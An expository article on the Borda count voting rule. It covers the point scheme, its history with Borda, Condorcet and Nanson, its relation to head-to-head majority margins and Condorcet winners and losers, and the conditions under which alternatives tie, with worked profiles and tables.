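# The Borda count: its points, Young's 1974 characterisation, and when alternatives tie

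## How does the Borda count assign its points?

The Borda count is a voting rule for choosing among several alternatives, such as candidates for an office or drafts of a law. Every voter ranks the alternatives from best to worst, each alternative earns a fixed number of points for its position in each ranking, and the one with the highest total wins. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a French mathematician and naval officer who read a paper on elections at the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1784. Slovenia uses it to fill the two National Assembly seats for its Italian and Hungarian minorities, and many societies and universities use it to elect officers.

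The Borda count also interests voting theorists because in 1974 the mathematician H. Peyton Young proved that it is the only voting rule that satisfies four short conditions. One of these conditions specifies when all the alternatives must tie.

### From ballots to totals

A ballot here is a strict ranking of all the alternatives, with no ties. Ballots with ties or gaps need extra conventions. The list of all the voters' ballots is called the profile. There are n voters and m alternatives. Each ballot gives m − 1 points to the alternative ranked first, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. With three alternatives, the points are 2, 1 and 0.

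The same thing can be put without mentioning positions at all. An alternative in position r has m − r alternatives below it, and m − r is exactly what position r pays. So each voter gives an alternative x one point for every alternative that she ranks below x, and the Borda total of x is

B(x) = the sum, over all n ballots, of the number of alternatives standing below x.

With n voters and m alternatives, an alternative that every voter ranks first gets the maximum of n(m − 1) points, and one that every voter ranks last gets 0. Each ballot awards (m − 1) + (m − 2) + ... + 0 = m(m − 1)/2 points, so the alternatives' totals always add up to n × m(m − 1)/2, which is useful for checking the arithmetic. Because this sum is fixed, one alternative can gain points only if others lose them.

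The Borda count is one of the positional scoring rules. Such a rule assigns fixed points to each position, never more to a lower position than to a higher one, and ranks the alternatives by their total points. Plurality, in which each voter names one favourite, is the positional scoring rule with points 1, 0, ..., 0. The veto rule uses 1, 1, ..., 1, 0, so the alternative with the fewest last places wins. Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) give Formula 1 and the Eurovision Song Contest as everyday examples. A Formula 1 driver's championship total depends only on where he finished in each race. The Borda count differs from the other positional scoring rules because its points fall by the same amount with each step down the ballot.

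### An example with 21 voters

Suppose that 21 voters rank three alternatives as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | B | C |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Plurality counts only first places, which gives A 8, B 7 and C 6, so A wins. A is first on 8 ballots and last on the other 13, so its Borda score is 8 × 2 + 13 × 0 = 16. B is first on 7 ballots and second on the other 14, so it scores 7 × 2 + 14 × 1 = 28. C has 6 first places, 7 second places and 8 last places, so it scores 6 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 19. The scores add up to 63, which matches 21 ballots of 3 points each. B wins under the Borda count, and A falls from first place to last.

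Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, use this profile to show what can go wrong with plurality. Thirteen of the 21 voters rank A last. In a choice between A and B alone, B would win by 13 votes to 8, and C would beat A by the same score. An alternative that loses every such head-to-head comparison by a strict majority is called a Condorcet loser, after the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), the mathematician and Borda's colleague at the Academy. A is a Condorcet loser, and plurality elects it. An alternative that beats every other head to head by a strict majority is a Condorcet winner. Here that is B, which beats A by 13 to 8 and C by 15 to 6.

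A profile has at most one Condorcet winner and at most one Condorcet loser, and may have neither. The Borda count picks the Condorcet winner in this example, but the definition of the points does not guarantee that it always will.

### Why 3, 2, 1 does as well as 2, 1, 0

Some writers give last place 1 point, others give it 0, and others use points that run from positive to negative. These differences do not matter as long as the gaps between neighbouring positions are equal.

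Suppose last place is worth a points and each step up adds b, where b is positive. An alternative x with k others below it on a ballot gets a + bk from that ballot. Its total over all n ballots is na + b × B(x), where B(x) is its Borda total under 2, 1, 0. Since na and b are the same for every alternative and b is positive, any equally spaced points give the same ranking as 2, 1, 0, including the same ties. Fujishige and Nakada (2026), in *Scoring Rules as Least-Squares Estimators*, prove that for every scoring rule, multiplying all the points by a positive factor or adding a constant to them leaves the collective ranking unchanged.

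In the example, using the points 3, 2, 1 instead of 2, 1, 0 adds one point per ballot to each alternative's total, or 21 points, and using 1, 0, −1 subtracts 21 from each total. The table below shows the results, along with those for plurality and one other rule.

| Points | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 16 | 28 | 19 | B, C, A |
| 3, 2, 1 | 37 | 49 | 40 | B, C, A |
| 1, 0, −1 | −5 | 7 | −2 | B, C, A |
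| 1, 0, 0 (plurality) | 8 | 7 | 6 | A, B, C |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 (Nauru) | 12.33 | 14 | 12.17 | B, A, C |

The equivalence holds for the order of the totals but not for their ratios. *Optimal Voting* (2026) also considers a lottery version of scoring rules, which picks the winner at random, with each alternative's probability proportional to its points. The constant changes these probabilities: the Condorcet loser A would win with probability 16/63 (about 25 per cent) under 2, 1, 0 and 37/126 (about 29 per cent) under 3, 2, 1. In the ordinary count, the highest total wins outright, so the constant does not affect the result.

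Fujishige and Nakada interpret the Borda count geometrically. Each ballot is written as a list of the points it gives to A, B and C, so A>B>C becomes (2, 1, 0). The average of the 21 lists is roughly (0.76, 1.33, 0.90). Of all possible lists of three numbers, this average has the smallest sum of squared distances to the ballots, so a Borda result can be seen as a compromise among them. This is not an argument for the Borda points in particular, since the averages under any other positional scoring rule have the same property.

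### Points with unequal gaps

The last row of the table gives the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which Nauru, a Pacific island state, has used to elect its parliament since 1971. Desmond Dowdall, then its Secretary for Justice, devised the scheme. It is positional, but the gaps between its points are unequal, and rescaling cannot make them equal. With three alternatives, first place is worth 1/2 more than second, while second is worth only 1/6 more than third. People sometimes describe the scheme as a variant of the Borda count.

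Rescaling makes the rules easier to compare. With three alternatives, one can always shift and stretch the points so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0, as Doi and Nakamura do. The value of second place, t, then identifies the rule. Plurality has t = 0, the Borda count t = 1/2 and the veto rule t = 1. Nauru's points become 1, 1/4, 0, which is halfway between plurality and Borda.

In the 21-voter profile the totals are then 8 for A, 7 + 14t for B and 6 + 7t for C. B is always ahead of C. B passes A, the plurality winner, once t exceeds 1/14, so even a very small reward for second places is enough to change the winner. C passes A only when t exceeds 2/7, so A can come first, second or last on the same ballots, depending on t. Nauru's t of 1/4 is just below 2/7, so the Nauru points give the same winner as Borda but leave A, the Condorcet loser, in second place.

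### More than one winner

If three voters cast the ballots A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, each alternative stands once in each position, so each has a Borda total of 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. Fujishige and Nakada also use this profile. The totals are 6 each under the points 3, 2, 1 and 0 each under 1, 0, −1. Head to head, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so there is neither a Condorcet winner nor a Condorcet loser.

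Changing the counting method would not break this tie. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the first ballot becomes the second, the second becomes the third and the third becomes the first, so the profile still contains the same three rankings. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike must therefore treat A, B and C the same. It could single one out only by using something outside the ballots, such as a coin toss, alphabetical order or a chairman's preference.

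For this reason, theorists usually define a voting rule as a social choice function, which assigns a non-empty set of winners to every profile. The set usually has one member, but in the three-voter profile all three alternatives have the same total, so they all win in a complete tie. A body that needs exactly one winner can add a tie-breaking method. The Borda totals also give a full ranking, and some authors study the rule in that form, but Young's 1974 theorem is about the set of winners.

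### Where the points came from

In his paper, translated by Richard Pulskamp as *On elections by ballot*, Borda argues against plurality voting. He sets out to refute the common opinion that the candidate with the most votes is the one the electors prefer, which he says is true for two candidates but can be false for more. In his example, 8 of 21 electors vote for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, and the 13 who do not vote for A all prefer both B and C to A. A wins because B and C split those 13 votes almost evenly. Borda compares B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

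Borda blames the ballot for collecting too little information, since an elector who names B does not say where he would place C. In the opening example, Borda himself leaves open how A's eight supporters rank B and C, and the profile worked through above is only one possibility. To demonstrate his own method, he gives one of the eight the ranking A>B>C and the other seven A>C>B. With the points 3, 2, 1, he obtains 37 for A, 42 for B and 47 for C, so C wins, although B won above. Seven voters have exchanged their second and third choices, which moves seven points from B to C but leaves the plurality votes at 8, 7 and 6. C is also a Condorcet winner in Borda's profile, and Barnett notes in *The French Connection* (2020) that Borda did not comment on this.

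Borda argues that the gaps in points between successive places should be equal. On a ballot that ranks A first, B second and C third, he sees no reason to suppose that the elector meant to put B nearer to one than to the other. He concludes that the superiority of A over B must count the same as that of B over C. Since all electors are equal, a given place must also count the same on every ballot. If last place is worth a, second place is then worth a + b and first place a + 2b. Borda says a and b can be any quantities, and he sets both to 1, which gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third.

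The step from "no reason to think the gaps unequal" to "equal gaps" is the weak point. De Grazia (1953), in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System*, rightly objects that the first does not justify the second. An elector may adore A and barely distinguish B from C, and the ranking will not show it. Borda's equal gaps are a default for someone who knows only the rankings. In a passage from his 1785 book, translated by Barnett, Condorcet describes the method as giving first place the value one, second place something less and third place less again, without requiring equal steps.

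De Grazia also objects that a first choice loses value relative to a second choice as candidates are added. This is true of the gap between first and second place as a share of the gap between first and last, which is a half with three alternatives, a third with four and a ninth with ten. The ratio of first-place to second-place points means little, because it depends on the arbitrary value of last place. It is 3 to 2 when the points are 3, 2, 1 and 2 to 1 when they are 2, 1, 0.

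Borda also worked out how large a plurality must be to guarantee that his method picks the same winner. In the worst case for the plurality leader A, every elector who does not rank A first ranks A last, and a single rival B is first on all those ballots and second on all of A's. If A has y first places, A's total is (m − 1)y and B's is (m − 1)(n − y) + (m − 2)y, so A wins only if y is greater than n(m − 1)/m. With three candidates, A needs more than two thirds of the votes. If there are 21 electors, 14 first places are not quite enough, since A and B could tie at 28 points each. With at least as many candidates as electors, A needs every first place. Borda thought this might justify the way a northern nation, named as Poland in the Academy's printed summary, elected its king.

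The only secure date for Borda's memoir is 1784, although it appears in the Academy's volume for 1781 and a footnote to it claims that he had presented the ideas on 16 June 1770. After going through the archives, Brian (2008) writes in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, "The date of 1781 is a fake." Condorcet announced a book on the theory of voting on 14 July 1784, and a week later Borda read his memoir, evidently to claim priority. Condorcet, who edited the Academy's publications as its Permanent Secretary, added the memoir to the volume then in press, which came out in 1784 under the earlier year. No historian has found a trace of the reading in 1770, though Brian thinks it plausible that Borda raised the subject around then, since members were discussing reforms of the Academy.

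Borda was not the first to propose the system, even if he presented it in 1770. Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman and philosopher, proposed much the same system in his *Catholic Concordance* of 1433–34, for electing the king who was to become Holy Roman Emperor. Günter Hägele and Friedrich Pukelsheim give the text in *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (2008), edited by Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto. A notary prepares paper slips, each with one candidate's name and the numbers from 1 up to the number of candidates. If ten men seem worthy of the office, every elector receives ten slips. Cusa recommended the system again in 1451, for clerical offices. Neither version seems to have been used, since Hägele and Pukelsheim discuss what would have followed "had they ever been used".

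The Academy elected members by Borda's version until Napoleon Bonaparte, himself a member, attacked the method in 1800 and a committee recommended another. Borda's memoir also describes a second procedure, which holds a separate election between every two candidates and adds up each candidate's votes across all of them. Borda proved that this always produces the same differences between candidates as the points do, and he preferred the points only because they are quicker to count.

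## What does a Borda total say about head-to-head contests?

Borda's points and his separate elections between every two candidates agree because they count the same preferences in a different order.

### One table, added up two ways

Take one alternative, x, and draw a table with a row for each ballot and a column for each of x's m − 1 rivals. Write 1 in a cell if that voter ranks x above that rival, and 0 if she does not. Each row adds up to the number of alternatives standing below x on that ballot, which is the number of points x earns from it. Each column adds up to the number of voters who prefer x to that rival, which is the vote x would get if only those two were standing. The grand total is the same whether one adds the rows first or the columns first, so

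B(x) = the sum, over all rivals y, of the number of voters who prefer x to y.

For B in the 21-voter profile, with identical ballots grouped together, the table looks like this.

| Ballots | B above A | B above C | Points per ballot | Points in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × A>B>C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 × B>C>A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 × C>B>A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Votes for B | 13 | 15 | | 28 |

B would get 13 votes against A and 15 against C, and 13 + 15 = 28 is its Borda total.

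Borda proved this for three candidates and thought it obviously extended to more. The Melbourne mathematician Edward Nanson wrote out the general argument in *Cases of More than Three Candidates*, a chapter of his paper *Methods of election* (1882).

### Margins and centred scores

The majority margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. On strict ballots these two numbers add up to n, so the margin is twice x's vote minus n. Adding up x's margins against all m − 1 rivals gives its centred Borda score, as Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, call it:

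centred score of x = 2B(x) − n(m − 1).

The centred scores of all the alternatives add up to zero, because the margin of x over y counts towards x's score and its negative counts towards y's. An alternative with a centred score of zero therefore has the average Borda total, which is n(m − 1)/2 in ordinary points.

In the 21-voter profile, A's margin over B is 8 − 13 = −5, B's margin over C is 15 − 6 = +9, and C's margin over A is 13 − 8 = +5. Each alternative's centred score is the sum of its margins over the other two.

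| | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda total | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 8 | 16 | −5 − 5 = −10 |
| B | 13 | – | 15 | 28 | +5 + 9 = +14 |
| C | 13 | 6 | – | 19 | +5 − 9 = −4 |

With n(m − 1) = 42, the formula gives the same figures: 32 − 42 = −10, 56 − 42 = +14 and 38 − 42 = −4. The scores hold less information than the margins, since B would also have +14 if it had beaten each rival by 7. Any set of margins is the sum of a part that determines the scores and a part that cancels out of them.

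The Borda ranking thus depends on the ballots only through the margins, whereas the plurality winner can change even when the margins don't. Suppose four more voters join the 21, two with B>A>C and two with the reverse, C>A>B. Their votes cancel in every pair, so all the margins and centred scores stay the same. But B now has 9 first places against 8 each for A and C, so the plurality winner changes from A to B.

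In *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) ask why a voting rule should depend on margins alone. They prove that, on strict rankings, a rule does so exactly when it meets two conditions. First, adding a ballot together with its reverse never changes the result. Second, if two voters both rank x immediately above y, the result is the same whichever of them switches to y above x. Borda meets the second condition because such a switch always moves one point from x to y, wherever the pair stands on the ballot.

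Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, fails the second condition. In an example from the same paper, 37 per cent of voters rank a Democrat first, a moderate Republican second and a more extreme Republican third. Another 3 per cent rank the Democrat first, the extreme Republican second and the moderate third. The remaining voters rank the Democrat last: 32 per cent of all voters put the extreme Republican first and 28 per cent put the moderate first. The moderate is eliminated and the extreme Republican wins. If the 3 per cent who support the Democrat move the moderate above the extreme Republican, the extreme Republican still wins. If the same number of the extreme Republican's supporters make that swap instead, he is eliminated and the moderate wins.

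### Condorcet winners, Condorcet losers and the average

A Condorcet winner has a positive margin against every rival, so its centred score is positive and its Borda total is above the average. It cannot come last, because the totals cannot all be above the average. A Condorcet loser has only negative margins and a total below the average, so some other alternative has more points. The Borda count therefore never elects a Condorcet loser, even as one of several tied winners.

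Nanson extends the argument to groups. Suppose the alternatives fall into two groups, and each member of the first beats each member of the second head-to-head. Contests within the first group add nothing to its combined centred score, because each margin is added for one member and subtracted for the other. Contests against the second group all add something positive. The combined score is therefore positive, so at least one member of the first group must score above average.

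*Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle* (Fishburn and Gehrlein, 1976) showed that Borda is the only positional scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. For three alternatives, one can prove this by constructing, for each other rule, a profile on which it elects a Condorcet loser. If the points are scaled to 1, t, 0, Borda has t = 1/2.

Doi and Nakamura use the following construction when t is greater than 1/2. L voters rank B>A>C and L voters rank C>A>B, so every pair is tied, but A has 2Lt points while B and C have L each. One more voter ranks B>C>A. A then loses to both rivals by a single vote, but still has the highest total if L is greater than 1/(2t − 1).

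When t is less than 1/2, the construction starts with L voters for each of the rankings A>B>C, C>B>A, A>C>B and B>C>A. Every pair is tied, but A has 2L points and B and C have L + 2Lt each. Adding the same extra voter makes A a Condorcet loser, but A still wins if L is greater than 1/(1 − 2t). Under plurality this takes nine voters, and A wins by 4 points to 3 and 2. It takes thirteen voters under the Nauru points and 2,005 when t = 0.499.

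Okamoto and Sakai (2019), in *The Borda rule and the pairwise-majority-loser revisited*, showed precisely how the size of the electorate matters. For any fixed number of voters, Borda is not the only safe scoring rule. With three alternatives and six voters, all scoring rules are safe, at least in the sense that a Condorcet loser never wins alone. Suppose A is the Condorcet loser, and a first place earns 1 point, a second place t and a last place 0. At most two of the six voters prefer A to B, and at most two prefer A to C. At best, then, A has two first places, or one first and two seconds, or four seconds, which earn 2, 1 + 2t or 4t points. None of these exceeds the average total of 2 + 2t. A can still share in a complete tie, under plurality if each alternative has two first places and under the veto rule if each has two last places. But Okamoto and Sakai also proved that for every scoring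 rule other than Borda, there is a number of voters above which the rule fails at every size.

A rule close to Borda is not always safer than one further away. Doi and Nakamura proved that for any scoring rule other than Borda, and any second rule, some profile makes the first elect a Condorcet loser while the second avoids it. Even t = 0.499 therefore does worse than plurality on some profiles. On average, closeness to Borda does help. Doi and Nakamura quote calculations by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes for three alternatives and 101 voters. In these, when a Condorcet loser exists, the probability of electing it is 4.7 per cent under plurality, 1.3 per cent at t = 0.2 and 0.1 per cent at t = 0.4. The probability rises again past Borda, to 4.5 per cent under the veto rule.

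Borda's guarantee for Condorcet winners is also unique among scoring rules. Brams and Fishburn report in *Voting Procedures* that John Smith proved in 1973 that every other scoring rule puts a Condorcet winner behind all its rivals on some profile. With three alternatives, this follows from the previous result by reversing every ballot. The reversal turns a Condorcet loser into a Condorcet winner, and an alternative that had p points under 1, t, 0 now has n − p points under 1, 1 − t, 0. If the first set of points elects a Condorcet loser on some profile, the second puts a Condorcet winner last on the reversed profile.

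Many more scoring rules meet a weaker guarantee, that an alternative ranked last by more than half of the voters cannot win. If A is such an alternative, it has fewer than n/2 points. The average total is n(1 + t)/3, which is at least n/2 whenever t is at least 1/2, so A cannot win under Borda, the veto rule or any rule between them. *How should we score athletes and candidates* (2019) finds the same for any number of alternatives among rules whose gaps change by a constant factor from one position to the next, provided the gaps do not get larger towards the top of the ballot. Of these rules, only Borda also guarantees that an alternative that loses every head-to-head contest cannot win, even if it is not last on most ballots.

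### A majority favourite that loses

Suppose three voters rank A>B>C and two rank B>C>A. A is first on three ballots out of five and beats both rivals by 3 votes to 2. The Borda totals are 6 for A, 3 + 4 = 7 for B and 2 for C, so B wins.

B leads because it beats C on every ballot, which outweighs its narrow loss to A. In centred scores, A's two margins of +1 add up to +2, while B's margins of −1 against A and +5 against C add up to +4.

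The Borda count guarantees only that a Condorcet winner will not finish last. With four alternatives and seven voters, even a majority favourite can finish third. Suppose two voters rank A>B>C>D, two A>C>B>D, one B>C>D>A and two C>B>D>A. Four of the seven voters rank A first, so A wins every head-to-head contest, but the Borda totals are 12 for A, 13 for B, 14 for C and 3 for D.

Condorcet pointed out in 1785 that Borda's method can pass over a Condorcet winner. In his example, which Barnett reproduces, 81 voters rank three candidates, and A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 first places and 31 second places. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, B wins by 109 points to 101. If a first place is instead worth 1 point, a second t and a third 0, B leads by 8(1 − t), so B beats A whenever a first place is worth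 more than a second.

No candidate in that example has more than half of the first places. Nanson wrote in *Condorcet's Theoretical Method* that he believed no one before him had noticed that the Borda count can reject a candidate whom an absolute majority prefers to all the others. In his example, five electors rank the candidates A>B>C, two rank them A>C>B and five rank them B>C>A. A is the first choice of seven of the twelve electors but loses to B by 14 points to 15.

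### Majority or strength of support?

Nanson objected that an election is meant to find the candidate whom a majority thinks fittest. His "fundamental condition", in the extract from his paper that *Parliamentary boundaries (Ireland)* reprints, is that a method must never be able to produce a result "contrary to the wishes of the majority". In the five-ballot example, three of the five voters rank A first, so A would beat B by 3 to 2 in a direct vote. B wins the Borda count because C is also standing, though nobody ranks C first. If C withdrew, A would win the count by 3 points to 2. A majoritarian sees no reason why the voters' opinion of C should decide between A and B.

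Brams and Fishburn use the same five ballots to make a practical complaint. If A's three supporters foresee the result, they can move B to the bottom and vote A>C>B. A then wins with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4, but the majority has to misreport its second choice to get this result.

Someone who accepts the objection can still use Borda's points. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, would elect the Condorcet winner, here A, and use the Borda totals only when there is none. Nanson proposed repeating the Borda count, each time excluding every candidate whose total is not above the average. A Condorcet winner's total is always above the average, so that candidate survives every round. On the five ballots the average is 5, so C is excluded with 2 points, and A then beats B.

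Defenders of the Borda count reply that a majority count ignores how strongly each voter prefers one alternative to another. The three voters who prefer A to B rank them next to each other, while the two who prefer B to A put C in between. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that putting a third alternative in between is evidence of a stronger preference. He imagines an observer with no prior information to distinguish the alternatives, so that any three levels of satisfaction are equally likely to belong to them in any order. If a voter ranks z between x and y, then x and y have the highest and lowest levels. If z is above or below both, x and y have neighbouring levels, which are closer together. The gap between x and y is therefore larger on average when z is between them. In Maskin's example, 45 per cent of voters rank x>z>y and 55 per cent rank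 y>x>z. With 100 voters and scores of 2, 1 and 0, x wins with 145 points to y's 110, although 55 voters prefer y to x, because the minority's preference for x over y appears stronger.

We can infer from this argument which gap is probably larger, but not by how much, and the five-ballot result depends on the amount. Suppose every voter's satisfaction is 1 with her first choice and 0 with her last, and A's three supporters value B at t. If A is chosen rather than B, they gain 3(1 − t) in total and the other two voters lose 2. Total satisfaction is therefore higher with B if t is above 1/3, and with A if it is below. Borda's equal steps set t to 1/2 by default, but we cannot tell from the ballots whether that value is right, or whether one voter's scale from 0 to 1 is worth as much as another's.

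Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, call such rank-based utilities arbitrary but use them to compare the two principles. When Borda overrules a majority, they measure the loss as the majority's lead divided by its votes. When majority rule overrules the Borda order, they measure it as the lead in points divided by the higher total. For A and B on the five ballots, the loss is (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3 under Borda and (7 − 6)/7 = 1/7 under majority rule. They find that the average loss over possible profiles and pairs is smaller under majority rule than under Borda. The second measure is flawed because adding the same number of points to every place changes it without affecting the election. Scoring the places 3, 2, 1 instead of 2, 1, 0 lowers it from 1/7 to 1/12. But adding points in this way can only lower the measured loss under majority rule, so it would strengthen their finding.

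## When do alternatives get the same Borda total?

In the five-ballot example, with three votes for A>B>C and two for B>C>A, B finishes one point ahead of A, the majority's favourite. Removing one ballot of each kind leaves two A>B>C ballots and one B>C>A ballot. A then has 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, B has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and C has 1, so A and B tie even though two of the three voters prefer A to B.

### Two alternatives with equal totals

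An alternative in position r earns m − r points, so its Borda total is nm minus the sum of its positions. Two alternatives therefore tie exactly when their average ranks are equal. A and B tie on the three ballots because A's positions (1, 1 and 3) and B's positions (2, 2 and 1) both add up to 5.

We can also find ties by counting how many places x stands above y on each ballot, with a minus sign if x stands below. These signed distances add up to B(x) − B(y), so x and y tie exactly when their sum is zero. For A and B the distances are +1, +1 and −2.

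Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A characterization of Black’s voting rule*, break the distances down further. If a voter ranks x above y, x gains one point on y for the preference itself and one more for each alternative between them. The other alternatives make no difference, because those below both x and y give a point to each, and those above both give a point to neither. So x and y tie exactly when

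votes for x over y + alternatives between them on those ballots = votes for y over x + alternatives between them on those ballots.

An alternative counts once for each ballot that ranks it between A and B. On the three ballots, A's side of the equation is 2 + 0 and B's is 1 + 1.

In an example from the same paper, five voters rank five alternatives, and x and w tie for first place with 13 points each.

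| Ballot | Places x stands above w |
|---|---|
| w>y>z>x>v | −3 |
| x>w>z>v>y | +1 |
| y>v>x>w>z | +1 |
| x>z>y>w>v | +3 |
| w>y>x>z>v | −2 |

Three voters prefer x to w, and their ballots have a total of two alternatives between x and w, so the sum is 5. Two voters prefer w to x, and their ballots have a total of three alternatives in between, so the sum is also 5.

If x and y are neighbours on every ballot, each ballot separates them by the same number of points, so they tie only if the voters split evenly between them. Barberà and Bossert point out that Borda and majority rule always agree on such a pair. If every voter prefers x to y, x gets more points than y on every ballot, so they cannot tie.

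The equation also restricts ties when the number of voters, n, is odd. Its two sides add up to n plus the number of alternatives between x and y, summed over all ballots. If the sides are equal, this total is even, so when n is odd, at least one ballot must rank something between x and y. That is impossible with only two alternatives, so they can tie only if n is even. With three or more alternatives, any electorate of at least two voters can produce a tie for first place. For three alternatives, two voters can cast A>B>C and B>A>C, and three can cast the ballots from the start of this section. Adding pairs of A>B>C and B>A>C to either example preserves the tie for larger electorates.

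Two alternatives can tie even when a large majority of voters prefers one to the other. With m alternatives, one voter who ranks y first and x last offsets m − 1 voters who rank x immediately above y. With ten alternatives, for example, x can beat y by 9 votes to 1 and still tie. No more lopsided split can produce a tie, because each ballot separates x and y by at least one place and at most m − 1.

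The totals also don't show which of two tied alternatives the majority prefers. Goto and Nakada compare the three ballots above with another three, one A>C>B and two B>A>C. The totals are again 4, 4 and 1, but now two of the three voters prefer B to A.

### When can all the alternatives tie?

In a complete tie, every alternative has the average total, n(m − 1)/2. This is a whole number only if n(m − 1) is even, so an odd number of voters cannot produce a complete tie among an even number of alternatives. For example, three voters who rank four alternatives give 18 points in total, which would be 4½ each. The closest they can come to a tie is 5, 5, 4 and 4, as with the ballots D>C>B>A, B>A>D>C and A>C>B>D.

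The same conclusion follows from the majority margins. With an odd number of voters, every margin is odd. With an even number of alternatives, each alternative has an odd number of rivals, so its centred score is the sum of an odd number of odd margins. That sum is odd, so it cannot be zero.

A single voter cannot produce a complete tie either, because the points on one ballot are all different. With two or more voters, a complete tie is possible whenever n(m − 1) is even.

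Mathematicians who study magic squares know this result in another form. In a table of the points with a row for each voter and a column for each alternative, every row contains each of the numbers 0 to m − 1 once, and in a complete tie all the columns have the same sum. A table with both properties is called a Kotzig array. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Constructions of regular sparse anti-magic squares*, trace the name to A. Kotzig, who used arrays with three rows to number the points and lines of networks. *A generalization of product construction of multimagic squares* (2015) contains the parity argument above. Cichacz and Froncek (2025), in *Magic squares on Abelian groups*, state the full theorem, which they credit to Marr and Wallis: an array with j rows and k columns exists if and only if j is greater than 1 and j(k − 1) is even. Their entries start from 1 instead of 0, which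 adds the same amount to every column.

### Building a complete tie

When the number of voters n is even, all alternatives get the same total if the ballots form pairs of opposites. An alternative with j others below it on one ballot has m − 1 − j below it on the reverse, so each pair gives every alternative m − 1 points. The n/2 pairs together give each alternative n(m − 1)/2 points.

An odd number of voters cannot all pair off, so the construction needs a block of three ballots that together give every alternative the same total. Here the number of alternatives, m, must be odd, so we write m = 2k + 1 and number the alternatives from 0 to 2k.

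- The first ballot gives alternative i exactly i points.
- The second gives i + k points to each alternative from 0 to k, and i − k − 1 points to each of the rest.
- The third gives each alternative whatever it still needs to reach 3k.

The second ballot is a valid ranking because its points run from k up to 2k and then from 0 up to k − 1, so each number from 0 to 2k occurs exactly once. On the third ballot, alternatives 0 to k need 2k, 2k − 2, and so on down to 0 points, and the others need 2k − 1, 2k − 3, and so on down to 1. Each number again occurs exactly once, so this ballot is a valid ranking too.

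With five alternatives, k is 2 and every total is 6.

| Ballot | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E>D>C>B>A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C>B>A>E>D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A>D>B>E>C | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Adding any ballot and its reverse extends the tie to five voters, with every total at 10. A second such pair extends it to seven, and each further pair adds two more voters. *Zero sum partition into sets of the same order and its applications* (2017) uses the same method, joining blocks of two rows to one block of three, to build a related kind of array whose entries are added as in a finite group, like hours on a clock.

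With three alternatives, the construction gives the rankings C>B>A, B>A>C and A>C>B, in which each alternative appears once in each position. This arrangement, with as many voters as alternatives, is a Latin square, which Cichacz and Froncek note is a special case of a Kotzig array. The table above is not a Latin square, since D has 3, 0 and 3 points and E has 4, 1 and 1.

### Splitting the margins in two

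Opposite ballots and the block of three ballots in the table both produce equal totals. With opposite ballots, every pair of alternatives is tied, but in the block of three, one alternative in each pair beats the other by two votes to one.

Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, explains the difference with a method from electrical engineering. He treats the alternatives as nodes of a circuit and each majority margin as a current between two of them. The currents can always be split into two parts that sum to the original. In the cyclic part, each alternative's total gains against some rivals equal its total losses to others. In the part Zwicker calls cocyclic, each alternative has a number, and the current between two alternatives is the difference between their numbers, so the currents around any closed loop add up to zero.

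The 21-voter profile from the beginning has 8 ballots A>B>C, 7 ballots B>C>A and 6 ballots C>B>A. The margins of A over B, B over C and C over A are −5, +9 and +5. With only three alternatives, the cyclic part must be the same on all three sides of the triangle, because each alternative's gain from one neighbour must equal its loss to the other. The score differences sum to zero around the triangle, so the cyclic part on each side is a third of the sum of the margins. That sum, which Zwicker calls the spin, is 9, so the cyclic part on each side is 3.

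| | Margin | Cyclic part | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −5 | +3 | −8 |
| B over C | +9 | +3 | +6 |
| C over A | +5 | +3 | +2 |
| Sum | +9 | +9 | 0 |

The last column follows from the Borda scores. For any number m of alternatives, the score part of the margin between x and y is x's centred score minus y's, divided by m. The centred scores here are −10, +14 and −4, so the score part for A and B is (−10 − 14)/3 = −8.

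The formula works because the terms (s(x) − s(y))/m, where s(x) is the centred score of x, add up to s(x) over all m − 1 rivals y. In that sum, s(x) appears m − 1 times, and the rivals' scores add up to −s(x) because all the centred scores sum to zero, so the total is ((m − 1)s(x) + s(x))/m = s(x). The score part therefore accounts for all of x's score, and what remains of x's margins adds up to zero, as the definition of the cyclic part requires. The split is also unique. If each alternative has a number p(x) and the differences between these numbers produce the right scores, then m × p(x) minus the sum of all the numbers must equal s(x), so each difference p(x) − p(y) must be (s(x) − s(y))/m.

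The Borda count thus depends only on the score part. Suppose 18 more voters join the 21, six with each of the ballots A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Each alternative gains 18 points, so the totals become 34 for A, 46 for B and 37 for C, and B's lead is unchanged. But the cyclic part rises from 3 to 9, which outweighs the −8 between A and B. A now beats B by 20 votes to 19, B beats C and C beats A, so B is no longer the Condorcet winner.

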